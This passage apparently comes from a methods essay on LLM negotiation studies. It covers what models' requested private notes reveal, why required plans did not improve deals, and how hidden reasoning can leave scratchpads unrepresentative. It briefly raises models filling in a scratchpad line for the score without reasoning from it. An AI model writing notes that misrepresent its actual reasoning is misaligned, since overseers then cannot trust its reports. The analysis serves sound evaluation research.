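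None of the studies here ran that test, but two of them changed the private text in cruder ways. In Davidson and colleagues' trial runs, mostly with GPT-3.5, negotiations went better when the model could see only its latest note while writing its message than when it could see none of its notes or all of them. The notes evidently had some effect.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* required each model to name one term to give up and one to demand in return before every offer. The individual turns looked more strategic. In one example, the buyer planned to give way on the down payment to get a better trade-in price for its old car, and asked for $7,000 for the car. The seller then planned to add accessories in return for cutting the trade-in price back to $5,000. Each plan made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's.

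The written plans did not improve the outcomes. Among informed models, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal was 0.053 without plans and 0.058 with them, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. I wouldn't read much into that rise, because two sets of 100 games that appear to have used identical conditions, with no information and no plans, ended without a deal 13% and 5% of the time. The lack of improvement is more convincing because the repeat with DeepSeek-R1 also found no clear gain in efficiency. Models can write reasonable-looking plans, and perhaps fill in a scratchpad line for the score, without bargaining any better.

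### Scores that never reach the page

The model may have worked out an offer's score without writing it down, for example because the sum was easy or a short note left no room. Its other decisions can help show whether it did. If it never writes a score but accepts nearly every offer worth 59 and almost none worth 55, it must be tracking the value somehow. A rough impression is then a poor explanation for any offer worth 52 that it accepts, though it may have misread a row. If it accepts offers worth 45 about as often as offers worth 65, it probably isn't working out their value at all.

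Some companies don't release their models' full reasoning, so researchers see only the scratchpad that the prompt requested. In one turn printed by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's private note and public reply total about 100 words, but the log lists 1,030 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of what the model generated apparently isn't in the transcript. In a similar turn by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the printed text accounts for most of the 721 tokens.

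A model like this could calculate 52 in its hidden reasoning, decide to accept, and leave a short note about a fair compromise. It could also miscalculate in its hidden reasoning and leave the same note. The researcher would file both deals under "never scored", so that group will be largest, and least informative, for models that do most of their reasoning out of sight. If the requested note does contain the correct 52, the hidden text matters much less, because the model had the right number before it accepted.
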